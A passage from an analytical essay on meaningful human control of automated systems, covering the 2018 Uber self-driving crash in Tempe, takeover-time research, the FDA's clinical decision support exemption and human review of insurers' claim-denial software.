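Now suppose that the first hospital solves its problem, so that the consultant thoroughly understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. The software still ranks patients correctly, but the hospital has built it in so deeply that no one can switch it off or change the order of patients. It is hard to call this control, yet it satisfies both 2018 definitions, read literally, because neither mentions an off switch.

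Defenders can reply that tracking already covers reasons to stop. If the doctors had a good reason to halt the software and it kept running, it would have failed the tracking condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that control has to be direct or close in time. They partly agree with the military scholar Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch it, even if nobody supervises the attack itself. But they think procedures alone are not enough, because the commanders must really understand the weapon. They add that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, not just someone to blame afterwards. If no one at the hospital can do anything, no one is capable in this sense, and the software is not under meaningful human control after all. Cavalcante Siebert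 and colleagues reach the same result more directly, since their third property includes a reasonable way to overrule the system.

The reply works, but it relies on more than the formal definition of tracing, which requires only understanding. The omission probably comes from guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a mechanism *would* respond to different reasons in other circumstances, and they say explicitly that the person need not be able to bring those circumstances about. That is reasonable when the mechanism is the person's own mind, but a machine is separate from the people who answer for it and can go wrong while they are thinking clearly.

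A tracking system would stop when it should only if it recognised the reason to stop. After the change of thermometers, the hospital's software would not detect that anything was wrong. A switch that works even if the software doesn't recognise the problem is therefore useful when tracking has failed. A related idea in alignment research is *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

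So even with perfect tracking, people don't have meaningful control over a system they can't stop, because they lack the authority and time to change what happens. They don't always need to be able to stop each individual decision. If the consultant could withdraw the software at the end of every shift, she would control how it treats tomorrow's patients but not tonight's. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the software could do in one night.

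## A self-driving test car and its safety driver: the Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could take over at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob beside her. But she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact, and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it.

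The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not decide who is legally liable.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, street-lit road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

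| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
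| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, and then had to predict its path mostly from the new label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. By default, it did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could predict a crossing from the person's movements, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

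This was a failure of tracking. The best reason to brake was that a person was crossing the road, but the car's behaviour did not depend on this until 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

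### Brakes that waited for the driver

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, there was no room to do so, and avoiding her required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of gravitational acceleration. Uber's software treated that as an emergency and held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to act, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began.

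After that second, the software braked up to its limit only if doing so would prevent the collision. If it was too late, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe it was too late, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the full 7 metres per second squared for the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph.

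The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its software was driving. This was because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Without driver input, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and got its own system and Volvo's to work together.

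### One driver and a camera nobody watched

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first loop of the route, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The safety driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction then. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she had instead been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

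When Vasquez started training in 2017, each car had two operators. One watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. That autumn, to run more cars, Uber gave both jobs to one person and supplied a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object if the operator watched a television show. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

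Uber's supervisors could check on drivers by watching the camera footage, but they told the NTSB that they rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used such reviews to catch 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, of whom it fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, and Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

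The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, a decision possibly due to drug-impaired judgement.

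### Who answered for it

Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. She returned the case to the original office, whose conflict of interest had ended with the decision on Uber.

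That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019), but no court convicted the company or any of its managers.

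### A moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure despite having had limited control over it. The operator then seems to be at fault, which protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the instrument they used instead gave a misleading reading. News reports still focused on human error.

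Elish thinks operators take the blame for some accidents but not all. She expects it when an accident is public at once and the operators seem to have had a chance to prevent it. The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s met neither condition. A software error caused the radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, but the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the public heard of the accidents. The press blamed the computer. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges, and television stations repeatedly showed the footage of the driver looking down.

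However, Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash, allowing for a bend in the road and braking distance. Vasquez also had the training and authority to brake. She therefore did not have "limited control", if that means the operator could not have prevented the accident.

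Her inattention still doesn't excuse Uber's design. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One could reasonably object that watching a television show is a choice, unlike a gradual loss of concentration, and that Vasquez knew the rule against phones. But Uber knew that drivers broke this rule, and its car relied on a single driver in exactly the situations its software could not handle.

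An attentive driver would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. According to Volvo's simulations, the automatic emergency braking that Uber had switched off would probably have prevented it too. Prosecutors charged only the driver, which supports Elish's view that blame shifts to the nearest person, even though the driver deserved some of it. Her claim that the technology keeps its good reputation fits this crash less well. The NTSB published the software's failures in detail, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber rewrote much of the system.

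### How long drivers need

Vasquez could take over quickly when something prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had control of the car three seconds later.

This is close to what experiments have found. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

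Average response times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when they felt ready, without an emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and about 6.1 after reading, but the slowest driver in each condition took more than 20 seconds. Christian Gold and colleagues reported in 2013 that drivers with five seconds' warning decided faster than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions.

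Most of these experiments measure how people respond to an alert. A safety driver has a harder task because she also has to notice software failures that trigger no alert. A company that allows three seconds for a takeover therefore assumes that the alert will come at least three seconds before the danger.

### A jury divides the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a similar accident involving an ordinary customer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

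Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

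McGee had better control than Vasquez in one respect, because he was pressing a pedal, but the jury held the manufacturer partly responsible for how he came to rely on the system. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while the criminal case in Arizona was limited to Vasquez's own conduct.

### What "control" means in traffic law

Lawyers had connected driving with the weapons debate before the Tempe crash. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2016) used the comparison mostly to warn weapons lawyers that "control" can mean many things, as he had learned from traffic law. For example, an engineer may picture sensors and motors, while a lawyer thinks of a person who delegates authority to a machine.

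Two international treaties, from 1949 and 1968, require drivers to be able to control their vehicles "at all times". Some Europeans feared this would obstruct automated driving. States amended one of the treaties so that a driver still counts as able to control the car if she can override its automated systems or switch them off. Systems that meet international technical regulations don't need to allow either. Smith pointed out that being able to control something is different from exercising control. If being able to override the system is enough, Vasquez was in control until the moment of impact.

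He also worried that an emphasis on human control would protect bad human decisions. Carmakers could fit speed limiters and alcohol locks, which would save lives by restricting drivers, but they generally do not. For cars that share the driving with a person, he described an arrangement in which the car and the driver monitor each other. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and adopted this arrangement, using a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

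Since then, driving has possibly become the most active area of applied research on meaningful human control outside weapons, according to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025). One model from this research scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert. In principle, it could score an Uber manager's control as well as a driver's.

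Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's car would have failed this test because its design depended on Vasquez to monitor it and intervene. If a car passes, an authorised company is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

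The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, but it must allow enough time to do so. The immunity ends when that time runs out. Evidence on takeover times therefore matters legally, because a period that suits the average driver would make slower drivers responsible for a car they do not yet control. The Act does not protect safety drivers in cars that still need watching, and they keep an ordinary driver's duties. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

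### Helpers who cannot brake

When a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, the human role moves to an office. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote assistants whom a car can contact in a confusing situation, such as a closed road. An assistant may answer a question or suggest a route, but the software keeps driving and can reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, with roughly half of the assistants in the Philippines. With about one assistant for every 43 cars, nobody is continuously watching each car.

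Such assistants are neither in the loop nor, in the usual sense, on the loop. They could not have saved Herzberg, because the car would have sent a request for help only after detecting an emergency, and Uber's software did not detect one until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The small staff is enough only if the cars do not all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion by standing in the road waiting for answers.

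## The US rule that clinicians must be able to review software's advice independently

In the US, medical software can be exempt from federal regulation of medical devices if a clinician can check its advice. The clinician's judgement then becomes the main safeguard. Britain takes a similar approach to cars that still need watching: the person watching the car keeps a driver's legal duties.

Congress added the rule, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The section excludes certain *clinical decision support* software, which helps clinicians choose tests and treatments, from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and companies often need its clearance or approval before selling them.

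### The four criteria

Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
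4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA published guidance interpreting these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the statute.

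The first criterion excludes software that analyzes scans or electrocardiograms, even if it explains its advice well. Software may use a radiologist's written report, because a person has already interpreted the image. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyzes it is excluded. Software that advises patients or their families does not qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

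### What a clinician must be able to see

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that companies provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
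- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The details about the data should let a clinician judge whether the company tested the software on patients like hers. Companies have to explain the basis of the advice even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. The FDA also wants companies to put the most important details first, so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed with information.

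The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, however well the software explains itself, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device. Hospitals can still use such alarms, but the FDA regulates them, and that regulation does not depend on a clinician catching every mistake.

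The National Law Review pointed out that the FDA's 2022 guidance did not define "time-critical", and the 2026 version still relies on examples. Some are less urgent than a sepsis alarm, such as software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. The FDA counts this as time-critical, although a doctor might have hours to think about the prediction.

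### A kidney patient with time, and one without

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, or kidney failure. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and compares them with practice guidelines.

The software meets the first two criteria because it analyses test results and guidelines, not images or continuous signals. It meets the third because it offers a doctor a list of options. To meet the fourth, the company identifies the guidelines and describes how it developed and validated the algorithm. The screen shows how the patient matches the guidelines' criteria for each option, and whether any expected data was missing. The decision isn't urgent, and the FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to understand the guidelines. If she doubts a suggestion, she can open the guideline,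 compare it with the test results and decide for herself.

Now suppose the company sells the same software for kidney patients who arrive in an emergency department with dangerously high potassium. The inputs, the list and the explanations are unchanged, but the doctor may have only minutes to choose. By the FDA's reasoning, the software now fails the fourth criterion, so it is a device.

### One recommendation instead of a list

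The FDA used to be much stricter about software that gives only one answer. Under its September 2022 guidance, any specific diagnosis, treatment plan or risk score failed the third criterion. The FDA's reason was that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information than to accept one item on a list. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribed this version in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite the year in the title. Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar distinction for weapons operators.

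The law firm McDermott told clients to expect more products to count as devices in *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022). McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". According to the lawyers Danzis and Dworkin (2026) in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, the FDA presented its January 2026 changes as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

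| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Account of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
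| Presentation | Plain language | Plain language, with the most important details first |

The correction of 29 January deleted leftover wording that treated time pressure as a reason to fail the third criterion. This makes little practical difference, because software that fails any one criterion is a device.

The FDA's tolerance for single recommendations matters more. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. In 2022 the FDA classed any software that produced such a risk score as a device. It now does not regulate the software in this example, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. In 2022 the FDA also classed software as a device if it picked a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy.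 The 2026 guidance exempts software that uses the same information to tell a doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a particular drug.

There is a good argument for the change. When only one antibiotic suited a patient, the 2022 policy gave companies a reason to have their software list worse ones too. The FDA also allowed ranked lists, and a busy doctor can take the top item every time, so a list never guaranteed that the doctor made a real choice.

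In practice, the company decides whether only one option is appropriate, and it does so before the doctor sees the recommendation. If the company is wrong, the doctor has no alternative on the screen to make her hesitate. The condition that only one option be appropriate is also hard to apply to the FDA's own cardiovascular example, because a risk score is not a treatment option. The 2026 guidance no longer includes the warning that single answers may increase automation bias, though it keeps the one about time pressure.

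### The case for the exemption

Supporters of the exemption reason that a doctor who can check software's advice is still the one deciding. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, written while the bill was before Congress, quoted one supporter calling this a "common-sense notion". He argued that if a physician can double-check the basis for every recommendation, the software only supports the physician and the FDA should not regulate it.

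This is persuasive for much of the software involved. A program that warns of a known interaction between two drugs does what a doctor could do with a reference book, but faster and without skipping the check. If the FDA had to clear every such program, hospitals might get fewer of them, and more patients might receive the wrong combination. The health secretary can also bring a type of software back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

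Hospitals broadly support the policy. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association described software recommendations as one of many inputs to a clinician's decision. It asked the FDA to permanently allow software to give a single recommendation, which the agency now tolerates only by choosing not to enforce its rules.

Evidence on safety is favourable but weak. Congress requires a report every two years on the software it exempted, and the fourth, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), found more benefits than risks. However, these reports also cover billing systems, fitness apps and electronic records. The first, the FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), included evidence "regardless of the rigor of the design". The agency has also admitted that there may be some underreporting,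 according to Medtech Insight's *Benefits Of Non-Regulated Medical Software Far Outweigh Their Risks*. This seems especially likely for decision support, because when a doctor follows bad advice and harms a patient, the hospital may well record the doctor's mistake without mentioning the software.

### Can anyone review a learned prediction?

The FDA does not exclude machine learning from the exemption, and it names AI among the approaches a company may describe. The best guide to what the FDA expects is its example of software that does not qualify. The software uses a patient's records and latest mammography report to list follow-up options after an annual mammogram. The company trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has time to study the evidence.

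The FDA still classes this software as a device because the doctor lacks three kinds of information. She doesn't know exactly which inputs the software uses or which variables most influenced its recommendation. She also has no details about the training and validation data, such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. A company that disclosed all this could apparently sell the same model as exempt software, even if nobody could follow its calculations.

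The kidney doctor can repeat the software's reasoning because the rule it applies is in the guideline and the facts are in the record. She can't do this with a model that learned thousands of numerical weights from past cases. She can only review evidence about the model, such as its test results and the main variables behind a prediction. Whether that would count as independent review depends on what "basis" means in the US rule.

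That evidence is still useful. If the training data included few women with dense breasts, a doctor has reason to discount the advice for such a patient. Anyone who learned that the classifier for wolves and huskies relied on snow would stop trusting it, without having to understand its calculations. But the doctor could not learn from any of this whether the model had weighed the facts correctly for a particular patient.

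The Food and Drug Law Institute's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* noted that it was unclear what standard would decide whether a clinician can "independently review" the basis for software's advice or avoids relying "primarily" on it. The second phrase is harder to apply to machine learning. Suppose a model recommends an extra scan that a doctor would not have ordered. If she looks again and finds a good reason in the record, she can order the scan on her own judgement. If she finds none but orders it because the model is usually right, she is relying primarily on the model. If she finds none and refuses, the patient loses the benefit of whatever the model detected. Machine learning could add most where it finds patterns that doctors can't see, but in those cases a doctor cannot follow the advice without relying primarily on it.

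Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, but they rely on trials that the FDA reviews before it approves the drugs. The comparison therefore supports using opaque software, but not exempting it from FDA review. The exemption works well for software that applies a guideline. For software whose predictions are learned from data, independent testing seems a better safeguard than asking each doctor to review a prediction she cannot reconstruct.

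Testing would also have to continue after the sale. The American Hospital Association warned that existing device rules do not fully cover bias, invented output and *model drift*, where accuracy changes over time. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing drift. The association recommended standards for evaluating AI after hospitals start using it, but only for AI that counts as a medical device.

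### Review on paper

The rule concerns only whether clinicians *can* review the advice. The software's status under the statute depends on its intended purpose, so it does not change if a hospital gives doctors two minutes per patient or if hardly anyone opens the explanation. Those doctors have formal control, and good labelling gives them some of the information they need for substantive control, but they may still approve nearly everything without reading it.

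Judging software by its intended purpose rather than its actual use is practical because a company controls its product's design and labelling, but not how many patients a hospital assigns to each doctor. If a product's legal status depended on staffing, the same software could count as a medical device in one clinic and be exempt in another.

The rule still encourages formal review. A company can earn the exemption by writing clear explanations, but the rule gives it no reason to find out whether doctors catch the software's mistakes. It might even prefer not to know, since a bad result would suggest that users rely primarily on the advice. Critics of government algorithms make this complaint more broadly about human oversight. Explanations that doctors ignore can still be useful, because a hospital committee can read them before buying the software.

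The FDA can already ask for better evidence, since its guidance notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could include some deliberately wrong recommendations, give clinicians as much time as they have on an ordinary day, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. Researchers have run similar trials, and a poor result would be a good reason to treat the software as a device.

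## Laws that require a clinician's decision: insurance denials and prescription renewals

The FDA's exemption requires only that a clinician be able to review software's advice. Many American states go further with health insurers, and require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

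### A list and a signature

Cigna's system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than modern AI. It checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna will pay for with each illness, and marks claims that don't fit for denial. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about one working week at that speed.

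That director's denials included a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He had bone pain, and the test confirmed his physician's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna wrote to him that the test was medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

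Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

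Cigna's reviews were fast because proper reviews are expensive. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the bills, so the company used to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Having a doctor read each file would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

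Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. In its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the federal insurance for older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure. ProPublica reported that reviewers overturned about 80 per cent of the refusals patients appealed, according to figures a congressional committee's chair cited when she demanded documents from Cigna. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be far below 80 per cent. But a wrong denial usually stands if the patient pays the bill instead of appealing.

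### UnitedHealth and the promise of a physician

UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that the company used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing facilities. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replied that the tool only helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

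The case now rests on UnitedHealth's promise to its customers, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. According to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), a judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on its internal AI review board, and on how it evaluated the staff who recommend care. The court did not require the company to disclose the source code.

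The staff evaluations may matter most. The news organisation STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied that target to individual patients, employees would have had almost no room in practice to disagree with the software. The court also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed to the increase, but it does not show whether a person or the software made each decision.

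No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for collecting evidence and for asking to sue on behalf of all affected customers (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

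### What California requires

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses both kinds of software. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, said in his office's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act* that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must also use the patient's own information where applicable, and cannot base its output solely on group data.

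The rules cover any "algorithm, or other software tool", so a simple list like PXDX counts. They also cover reviews after treatment, so Cigna's argument that nobody went without care would not exempt it. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. Ordinary staff may approve a request without a doctor.

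California's Department of Managed Health Care enforces the rules for health plans. It checks compliance during periodic visits, and it can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The state's Insurance Commissioner oversees the other insurers that the law covers.

Arizona, Nebraska and the federal government word their rules differently. The last column of this table shows how each rule would apply to a doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files.

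| Rule | What a denial on medical grounds requires | Signing a batch unopened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A competent licensed professional reviews the patient's history and circumstances | Violates the rule |
| Arizona, from July 2026 | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Violates the rule |
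| Nebraska, LB 77 | An AI algorithm is not the sole basis for the decision | Arguable, since the insurer could call the doctor's signature a second basis |
| Medicare Advantage | A professional with relevant expertise reviews the denial, and the plan considers the individual patient's circumstances | Violates the rule |

The Medicare rules matter for cases like UnitedHealth's because federal law largely overrides state rules for these plans. In 2024 federal officials told insurers that software may help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment. If a plan rejects a patient's appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. This is a real outside check, but it happens only if the patient appeals.

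### Catching a doctor who signs everything

None of the four rules sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a rate of overturned denials that would trigger an investigation. California's time limits for insurers, five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, are maximums. If a doctor looks at each file for ten seconds and then agrees with the software, a regulator would have trouble proving that she did not consider the record, because she has technically looked at it.

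Better-worded laws alone would probably not have prevented the practice ProPublica described. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" denials would already struggle to comply with its law, and a former California insurance commissioner had similar doubts about compliance with his state's rules. Regulators needed evidence, which Cigna had in a monthly scorecard of each doctor's PXDX case count. Requiring insurers to report such counts would be an easy way to expose the most extreme cases.

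A minimum time would be easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. It would also be expensive. If the director with 121,000 denials had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken about 10,000 hours, which is roughly two months of work for 30 doctors. Muney is therefore right that individual review would require many more medical directors. But insurers could avoid much of this expense by paying small claims, as Cigna once did.

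Outside doctors could instead review a random 5 per cent of those denials in about 500 hours, which is less than two doctors' work over the same period. Unlike appeals, a random sample includes patients who gave up. The review could reveal a bad rule on the list, and correcting that rule would help everyone it affects, although the review would not directly help most patients who were wrongly denied. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and to assess their own compliance, but it does not require this kind of independent check on their doctors.

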